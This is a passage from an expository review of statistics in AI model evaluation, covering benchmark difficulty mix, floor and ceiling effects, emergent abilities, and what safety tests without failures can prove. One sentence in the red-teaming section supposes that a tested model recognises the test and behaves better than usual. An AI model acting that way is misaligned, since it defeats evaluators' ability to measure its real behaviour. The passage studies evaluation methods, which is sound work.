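so it depends on the choice of questions as much as on the models. They propose two diagnostics. The mismatch is the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale to match the mix of difficulties that the evaluator cares about. The largest gap is the widest stretch of the scale with no questions in it.

If $\Delta(z)$ never changes faster than a rate $L$ along the scale, the measured gap differs from the gap under the intended mix by at most $L$ times the mismatch. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a mismatch of 0.164 against an even spread of difficulties. If one model's lead grew steadily from zero on the easiest questions to 50 points on the hardest, the measured lead could be off by up to about 8 points.

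The largest gap in difficulty between a benchmark's questions limits what the benchmark can detect. If a method improves a model only within that gap, the score doesn't change, and repeating the test won't reveal the improvement. In this worst case, the power equals the false positive rate.

Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of problems in 25 benchmarks, using 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) for most of them. Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10 against an even spread of difficulty, and eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. HumanEval has both faults, but they often occur separately. MATH-500 is badly mismatched but has no large gaps. The 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that developers often use to track reinforcement learning, are spread fairly evenly but leave a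 gap of 0.179.

There is some evidence that the mix of question difficulties affects rankings. Sun and colleagues removed questions from eight mathematics benchmarks to make their difficulties more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, and for Minerva-Math it rose from 0.601 to 0.790. Removing the same number of questions at random raised the average only to 0.895.

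The diagnostics can miss ceiling effects because Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark so that its easiest question is at 0 and its hardest is at 1. A benchmark of only easy questions could have a perfect mismatch score and no large gaps, and still put every current model at the ceiling. The worst case for gaps is also rather pessimistic. In the item response model they use to estimate difficulty, greater ability raises the chance of success at every level of difficulty, so an improvement confined to a narrow range would contradict the model.

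That model gives every item the same discrimination. It fit better than the two-parameter version on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, by a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters. This could mean that the items discriminate about equally well, but 12 models are also few for estimating a separate discrimination for each item.

### Floors made by guessing

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. Item response theory handles this with a third parameter $c$, the chance of guessing correctly:

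$$p = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Guessing makes a floor effect much worse. The two methods in the first row of the table succeed on 1.0% and 1.6% of questions when guessing is impossible. With four options per question, their scores rise to 25.7% and 26.2%. The gap shrinks by a quarter, and the noise, which was small near zero, rises almost to its maximum. Detecting the gap then takes about 132,000 questions per method instead of 5,000.

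Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, show how long real models can stay on such a floor. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and tracked their scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On MMLU, scores stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Three other benchmarks showed the same pattern, but on the remaining eight, scores improved from the beginning. If two pretraining methods both left the loss above 2.2, their models would score near 25% on MMLU however much the methods differed, but their scores on HellaSwag, one of the eight, might well differ.

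### Floors made by all-or-nothing scoring

Scoring rules can create a floor even when guessing the right answer is nearly impossible. Suppose a model adds large numbers and gets a point only if all five digits of the answer are right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability $p$, its chance of earning the point is $p^5$. Improving from 30% to 40% per digit raises the score only from 0.2% to 1.0%, so the model seems to fail the test both times. The same 10-point improvement from 80% to 90% raises the score from 33% to 59%.

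Detecting the improvement from 30% to 40% would take about 1,600 sums per method under this rule. If each digit earned a fifth of a point, detecting it would take about 70 sums per method.

This arithmetic is central to a debate about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many sudden jumps came from the metric. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplication and addition. When the whole answer had to be correct to score a point, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the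 smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. The original tests had been too small to distinguish a very low score from zero.

In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gave a point only if the model gave the right option the highest probability.

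Critics have objected to both the statistics and the interpretation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would not count as a jump under the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen for jumps, though most people would call that one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. This seems right for arithmetic, since one wrong digit can put a five-digit sum off by ten thousand, and the four correct digits are then no use to someone who needs the total.

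There is also evidence that some jumps persist under a smoother metric. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU using the probability a model gives the right option, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, another smooth metric, did improve before the threshold, but a model can improve its Brier score just by spreading its probability evenly over the options instead of being confidently wrong.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with hundreds of different random seeds and tested them on longer sums than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed. The clusters persisted under a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, so a jump in a plot with one run per size could mean only that the run at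 the next size landed in the upper cluster. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds causal evidence that some jumps reflect a change inside the model. Intervening on a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, produced a capability before it arose naturally in training.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them. So when models trained with two different methods both score at the floor, a finer metric will reveal any progress that the scoring rule hides, but no metric will help if neither model has begun to learn the skill. If results fall into two clusters, a single run per method can show a huge difference between equal methods, so it is better to compare the share of successful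 runs than the average score of one or two.

Finer metrics can help a great deal. Heineman and colleagues replaced the usual scores with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability a model assigns to the correct answer. Among models with a billion parameters, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. With bits per byte, the ranking of small models on GSM8K agreed with the ranking of larger ones for 77% of pairs, up from 46%, which is about chance.

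A more stable ranking may still not be the one users need. A model can assign a higher probability to the reference answer without being able to produce a correct answer, and a model trained by reinforcement learning may solve a problem in a way quite unlike the reference. Bits per byte is therefore most useful for small models early in development, when they would otherwise score near zero.

### When a ceiling is good news

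A test that every model passes may show that the problem is solved. If a company needs a model to extract dates from its invoices, and two training methods both score 99.9% on a large, representative sample of them, it can choose the cheaper method. A harder test might show that one method is much better at reading damaged handwriting, but that wouldn't matter if the company receives only printed invoices. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about their own diagnostic, saying that an uneven mix of difficulties isn't a flaw when it matches the intended use.

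This defense supports the claim that both methods are good enough, but not that they are equally good. It also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A developer can't rely on it if they test the model on easy questions and then sell it for hard ones, or if the test questions leaked into the training data.

Strong models that all answer a question correctly may still solve it in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares transcripts of models' correct solutions and observes that they can differ substantially on tasks with many steps, even when every model succeeds. Whether the differences matter depends on the use, but they might if one solution takes ten times as long or deletes files along the way.

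### Points, failure ratios and log-odds

The same gap of 0.5 in log-odds can look large or negligible depending on the scale.

| Scores of A and B | Gain in points | Reduction in failures | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% and 1.6% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 50.0% and 62.2% | 12.2 | 24% | 0.5 |
| 99.0% and 99.4% | 0.4 | 39% | 0.5 |

Percentage points are the right scale when each success is worth about the same and the test resembles actual use. Near the ceiling, B completes four more tasks per thousand. If a person checks each result anyway, that gain may not justify a more expensive training method.

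The failure ratio is more useful when failures are harmful and the model is used very often. Over ten million requests, A would fail about 100,000 times and B about 61,000 times. The ratio also suits long tasks in which one mistake makes the whole task fail. In a 100-step task of this kind, a model that gets 99.0% of steps right finishes 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.4% right finishes 54% of the time (assuming that errors are independent and the model can't correct them). But a failure ratio should be reported with the underlying rates, because halving a risk of one in a billion is rarely worth much.

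Log-odds are useful for comparing results across tests of different difficulty, or for predicting how two methods would differ on harder questions. The prediction depends on the item response model being roughly right. If method B only improved the formatting of easy answers, its lead of 0.5 on easy questions would disappear on hard ones.

Log-odds also magnify differences between small numbers of failures. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) estimated widely different abilities for 67 models that all scored above 95% on the same safety test, but the estimates for the best models are based on very few unsafe answers. A model with no failures has infinite log-odds on the raw data, so any finite estimate of its ability depends partly on the statistician's assumptions.

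## What a safety test with no failures shows

Safety tests often check for failures so rare that a good model completes the test without one. The model's true failure rate may still not be zero, because a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on that rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons the same warning about complications they had not yet seen.

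### The rule of three

If a model fails on a share $p$ of all prompts, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent prompts without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = -2.996$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures on n prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. For a model with no failures on all of them, the exact limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

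The clean result is compatible with anything from no failures to about 5,700 in a million similar requests, so the upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire in later calculations. It recommends stating what one believed before the test and updating that belief with the result.

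Estimating a rare failure rate takes much more data than showing that it is below a given limit. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to compare their death rate with the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

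### Why comparing two models takes more prompts

A clean result on 299 prompts is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than 1% of the time. Showing that a new training method has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% is much harder. For a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, the earlier sample-size formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.005 \times 0.995)}{0.005^2} \approx 3{,}700$$

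prompts for each model at 80% power. A two-sided test needs about 4,700. Neither figure allows for run-to-run variation.

The number is large because the comparison depends on a few failures. On 520 prompts, the first model would fail 5.2 times on average and the second 2.6 times. The safer model would still fail at least as often as the other about 22% of the time. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, both models would have no failures 46% of the time.

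The eight public test suites examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* have low power to detect this fall because even the largest has only 2,100 prompts. AdvBench has 22.6% power, and HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has 18.7%. XSTest has the lowest power (14.9%) and SafetyBench the highest (59.3%), but neither measures harmful answers. The 250 XSTest prompts in the analysis are harmless and test whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The power calculation uses only the number of prompts and an assumed failure rate, so it describes what a test of each size could detect and doesn't rank the suites by quality.

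Seven of the same eight suites do have the 299 prompts needed to put an upper limit of 1% on one model's failure rate. Four of the eight could also reliably detect a drop in the failure rate from 8% to 4%.

### How much a clean result should change beliefs

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%, and then sees no failures on 520 prompts. The chance of that result is $0.99^{520}$, or 0.5%, if the rate is 1%, and $0.995^{520}$, or 7.4%, if the rate is 0.5%. The result is therefore 13.7 times as likely at the lower rate. The even starting odds become 13.7 to 1 in favor of the lower rate, so the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to 6.8%.

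The ratio of these two chances is called the likelihood ratio. If $p_u$ is the higher failure rate and $p_s$ the lower one, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

A value of 1 means the result favors neither rate, and a value near zero is strong evidence for the lower rate. The table gives the odds for whichever rate the result supports, and includes the case of exactly one failure in 520 prompts.

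| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at each rate | A clean result favors | One failure favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% and 7.4% | the lower rate, 13.7 to 1 | the lower rate, 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% and 77.1% | the lower rate, 1.30 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.54 to 1 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% and 97.4% | the lower rate, 1.03 to 1 | the higher rate, 1.95 to 1 |

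In the second row, a test with no failures reduces the probability of the higher failure rate from 50% to 44%. In the third row, the probability falls only to 49%, because a model with either rate would almost certainly pass.

How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the evaluator should want odds of 100 to 1 that the model is safe before releasing it. Starting from even odds, that takes 915 prompts without a failure when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. For even rarer failures, a developer would probably need another kind of evidence.

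### When one failure outweighs a clean result

If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate. The evaluator would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so a single failure is closer to the result expected at 0.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a test with no failures as outweighing a single failure at this rate. A test with no failures is stronger evidence for the lower rate, but "outweighing" is a little misleading because both results favor that rate.

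With 520 prompts, a single failure is evidence that the tested model is the worse one if the worse model's failure rate is below about 0.27%. Below about 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures would have been. It still can't shift the odds by more than a factor of two, because the worse model is assumed to fail only twice as often as the better one.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain dangerous output, but if that output is very rare, a test with no failures gives little evidence about whether the model can produce it.

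### Why provoking failures is not enough

A tester might try to get around the shortage of failures by making the test harsher. This helps only if the harsher test still separates safe models from unsafe ones. If a procedure makes an unsafe model fail with probability $q_1$ and a safe one with probability $q_0$, the likelihood ratio of a clean result over $n$ independent trials is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

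Suppose a team of testers can make unsafe models fail in 90% of attempts and safe ones in 10%. If the team tries once and the model doesn't fail, the odds that it is safe increase ninefold. On an ordinary benchmark where unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, a model would have to answer about 4,400 prompts without failing to provide as much evidence.

If safe models failed the test 85% of the time and unsafe models failed it 90% of the time, five clean attempts would raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only 7.6. If both kinds of model failed 90% of the time, a clean attempt would be no evidence of safety, even though the test would look tough. Readers therefore need the failure rates for both safe and unsafe models to judge a test.

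Developers can estimate $q_1$ by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, but they also need to run it on models known to be acceptable. The estimate will be too high if the model under test, unlike the control, recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

In such calculations, a hundred prompts count as one trial if the tester adapts each one to the previous answer. An independent second trial requires starting from scratch.

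### Related prompts and repeated answers

Fixed benchmarks have a milder version of the same problem, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. With groups of ten prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the variance is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as large as for independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then give about as much evidence as 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result would rise from 1 in 174 to roughly 1 in 90. This is only an approximation, but correlation always weakens the evidence, because it makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate.

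Repeating the same prompt can reveal failures that a single attempt misses. If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, it will pass a single attempt 95% of the time and twenty attempts in a row 36% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimates of failure probability were near zero with few samples and settled at a higher level with more.

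Evaluators then have to say whether they are counting prompts or answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts, with five answers sampled per prompt. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and the published figures don't show what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

### Judges that make mistakes

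Researchers usually have an automated judge, such as another language model, decide what counts as a failure. The failure rate therefore depends on the judge's rules as well as on the model being tested. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had one judge rate 1,040 answers for harm from 1 to 5. The failure rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as failures, and 1.3% when only ratings of 5 did.

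Judges also make plain errors. If the true failure rate is $r$, and a judge flags a share $d$ of real failures and a share $f$ of safe answers, the reported rate is

$$r_J = d\,r + f(1-r)$$

If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a true failure rate of 0.5% is reported as 1.45%, and 69% of the flagged answers are safe. *The First Positive* gives a more extreme example from medicine, a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags 1 healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

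False alarms make comparisons harder too. With this judge, a fall in the true rate from 1% to 0.5% looks like a fall from 1.89% to 1.45%. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 10,200 prompts per model instead of 3,700.

Missed failures weaken a clean result more, because the upper limit has to be divided by $d$. Wan and colleagues compared eight judges with a human reviewer, who counted 48 harmful answers among the 1,040. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of them. If a judge missed failures this often, a clean result on 520 prompts would only put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 1 in 47.

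Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for these errors by solving the equation for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{r_J - f}{d - f}$$

People have to label some answers to estimate $d$ and $f$, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the result. This uncertainty can be very large when failures are rare. If people label 100 safe answers and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the standard error of that rate is about one percentage point, twice the 0.5% failure rate being measured. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of a point would take about 9,900 labeled safe answers, and running the judge on more prompts wouldn't reduce it.

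Having people check every flagged answer is often less work, since there are few of them. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures, so people also need to check a random sample of the answers that the judge passed. If they check 3,000 of these and find no failures, then by the rule of three they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the answers the judge passed are failures.

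Kaplan argues that a judge's errors matter less in comparisons because they cancel if the judge makes them equally often for both models. False alarms do cancel in that case, but the measured gap is still only $d - f$ times the true gap. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% for one model and 1.5% for the other, two equally safe models would appear to differ by about half a percentage point, as much as the improvement in the earlier example.

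Judges do treat models differently. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the human reviewer found failure rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, which is no significant difference. OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, a significant difference, largely because it flagged 32 of Llama-3's refusals. The HarmBench classifier put Llama-3 ahead instead, at 1.9% against 4.4%, although that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. (All the human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point and not a perfect standard.)

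Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of judge error can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case on biology questions where the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. In that case, the correction ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

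### Prompts that differ from real use

A test with no failures limits the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is unsurprising for tests of harmful requests, and it doesn't show how close the prompts are to what malicious users ask. But if a model fails on a kind of request that is rare in the test and common in use, the 1 in 174 limit doesn't apply to how often users will see failures.

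Deployment also involves far more prompts than any test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a harmful behavior, instead of just counting failures. The highest probability found rises predictably as the number of queries grows, and the paper uses this trend to forecast behavior at up to 1,000 times as many queries.

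When a dangerous task has several steps, the risk depends on whether an AI agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-step task in which the agent fails all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that 1% limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the untested assumption that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than from the starting points the testers prepared.

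## What audits of existing benchmarks have found

Low power is common well beyond safety tests. Several groups of researchers have audited benchmarks to find out how well they separate models. The groups disagree about how to measure the problem, and some make the statistical mistakes they warn about.

### Estimates of power since 2020

Card and colleagues estimated power by simulation. They assumed a true difference in accuracy between two models and a share of questions that both would get right or both would get wrong. They then generated thousands of artificial test results from these assumptions, ran McNemar's test on each, and counted how often it detected the difference. McNemar's test is a significance test that uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

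To choose realistic assumptions, they collected 119 published comparisons on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that researchers used at the time to rank models. They also obtained the answers of ten strong models to see how often such models agree. The table gives their results for five of the tasks, in percentage points.

| GLUE task | Questions | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
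|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tasks, a typical improvement was too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues predicted adequate power for only 46% of all the improvements that papers had reported. The actual share may be lower, because the prediction relies on published gains, which tend to exaggerate the true ones.

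Researchers often score machine translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many phrases a translation shares with a human one. BLEU is calculated over a whole test set rather than averaged over sentences, so the usual formulas don't work. Card and colleagues therefore used a different simulation, which estimated how much swapping two systems' translations of individual sentences would change the gap between their scores. Using figures from four English–German comparisons, they concluded that a typical test of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point, slightly below the usual target.

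Studies with human raters had less statistical power. In the most common design at a leading conference in 2019, three people rated each of 100 texts. If raters and texts vary as much as they did in most of the data Card and colleagues examined, this design has adequate power to detect a difference only if it is at least a fifth of the rating scale.

Card and colleagues recommended calculating power before running a comparison, and enlarging or retiring tests like MRPC and SST-2. Some developers now do something similar. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes how its developers measured the noise in each benchmark and replaced subsets of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could. They also dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, because models kept switching which answer they favored.

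Public rankings contain many gaps between models that are too small for the benchmarks to detect reliably. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons between five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. A gap counts as resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a true gap of that size with 80% power, which requires a measured gap of at least 2.8 standard errors. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved, including all seven gaps of two points or less. All 23 gaps above five points were resolved.

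This standard is stricter than statistical significance. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B are 0.46 points apart on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag. This gap falls just inside the 5% threshold under one version of the significance test and just outside it under another. Kotawala's standard would require about twice as many questions.

Kotawala also looked at the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbors in the ranking were unresolved, or six if the test's 14 subjects are treated as clusters. For example, the models in fourth and fifth place are 6.6 points apart. Detecting a gap that large would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 with clustering, because the lead comes mainly from certain subjects. Clustering makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range that the test could have covered.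 The calculation that treats questions as independent is closer to right for someone who cares about exactly these 14 subjects.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, drawn mainly from model developers' own reports. They wanted to know how many of these benchmarks could still separate the best models, and which features keep a benchmark useful. For each one they took the five best models and compared the lead of the first over the fifth with the noise in the scores. If the two scores are $s_1$ and $s_5$ and the benchmark has $n$ questions, the saturation index $S$ is

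$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls toward zero as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high starting at 0.7 and very high starting at 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

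The formula's weak point is that it uses $\sqrt{n}$ where the ordinary one uses $n$, so a test of 10,000 questions counts as 100 and the standard error comes out ten times too large. Akhtar and colleagues explain that a few very large benchmarks would otherwise have tiny standard errors and very low saturation. But very large benchmarks really can detect smaller gaps. Some discount for related questions is reasonable, but the square root discounts far too much. It reduces DROP's 9,622 questions to 98, while Miller estimates they are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones.

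The paper gives full figures for five benchmarks, which makes it possible to recalculate the index with the real number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Lead of first over fifth, in points | Published index | Index with the real $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
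| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from high saturation to the lowest of the paper's five bands. Across all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stay in the same band when the formula uses the real number of questions. If the formula ignores the number of questions, 23% stay, and if it uses the top three models instead of the top five, 48% stay. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence for how benchmarks rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

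Using the real $n$ wouldn't fully repair the index. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would still exceed the bottom one by about 1.6 standard errors on average. That lead gives an index of about 0.07, which falls in the paper's low-saturation band. On MATH-500, the first model made four mistakes and the fifth made nine, a lead of 1.4 standard errors with the real $n$. Equal models would differ by at least that much on average through chance alone, so the published verdict on MATH-500 is right even though the corrected index is low.

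### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues say that a benchmark has stagnated when it can't tell the top models apart, and is saturated only if those models also score near its ceiling. A new training method could still produce a large gain on a benchmark that has stagnated but isn't saturated, but hardly any on a saturated one. In conference slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation, which can end when a new kind of model arrives.

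Scores can also plateau because the test is faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. A better training method can't raise the score on such tasks by teaching the model to solve them correctly.

The index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling, and the top models are always near that score. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. So at least one of the 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation has only stagnated by the paper's own definition.

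In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected published scores for 117 models on 158 benchmarks. They rated each benchmark on separation (how widely the models' scores spread), headroom (how much room remains above those scores) and how many capable models have published scores on it. Separation and headroom had a rank correlation of only 0.46. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a customer-service test, got 0.90 for separation but 0.11 for headroom, so it separates the models in the sample well but may not separate their successors. ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual questions, got 0.52 for separation and 0.87 for headroom. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first overall, while HumanEval, MMLU and GSM8K all ranked below 110th.

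Zhu and colleagues count two models as separated if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range from the lowest score to the highest, a threshold that isn't based on sampling error. By this measure HumanEval separates every pair of models, but only four models in the sample report a score on it, and the threshold is about 0.3 points. Each of its 164 problems is worth 0.6 points, so solving one more problem counts as a separation.

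### Why some benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. In a regression on many features, age and test size had the most consistent associations with the index. The association with test size follows partly from the formula, which includes the test size $n$ and gives a larger test a lower index for the same five scores.

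Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, have lasted well. But the crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, so the effect of authorship is hard to separate from the effect of age. Expert authorship also doesn't prevent saturation, since the paper classifies MATH-500, which is saturated, as expert-written.

Akhtar and colleagues' finding about private test sets, which developers keep secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, is much weaker than it sounds. They found no significant difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. In their slides, Akhtar and Reuel say that private test sets have "no protective effect" once the general character of the questions becomes known.

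The comparison involved four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. With 29 of the 60 saturated, chance alone would leave all four private ones unsaturated 6.5% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, comparing the number of saturated benchmarks in each group would not have given a significant result. Comparing the index values gives somewhat more power, but four benchmarks are still far too few to rule out a large benefit from secrecy. Akhtar and colleagues treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that secrecy doesn't help, a mistake Altman and Bland warned about.

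The paper also reports that benchmarks with open-ended questions take no longer to saturate than multiple-choice ones. That comparison is better balanced, with 31 benchmarks against 28, but it would have 80% power only if the shares of saturated benchmarks differed by about 37 percentage points.

### Signal and noise in small experiments

Developers often need to choose between training designs before they can afford to train a large model. They train small models with each design and hope that the better one will still be better at full size. Heineman and colleagues studied which benchmarks are reliable for this purpose, using 30 benchmarks and 375 models. If $m_j$ is the score of the model trained on text collection $j$, and $\bar{m}$ is the average over the collections, their signal and noise are

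$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar{m}}, \qquad \text{noise} = \frac{\text{SD of the last few saved versions of one model}}{\text{mean of those versions}}$$

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of text collections that small models rank in the same order as billion-parameter models. Guessing would give 50%. Decision accuracy has a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, so the ratio explains about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks.

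Comparing saved versions of one model takes much less computation than training it many times. To check whether it is a fair substitute, Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. Benchmarks that varied more between saved versions also varied more between training runs. Comparing saved versions therefore helps developers identify noisy benchmarks, but this result doesn't prove that the two kinds of noise are equally large.

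The paper tests three ways to improve decisions. The first is to drop noisy parts of a benchmark. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the full test. On AutoBencher, whose questions come from a language model, keeping six topics raised it by 5 points. Bad questions explain some of the low ratios. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Subjects that separate one set of models well may separate another set less well, so a developer would want to check the selection on new models.

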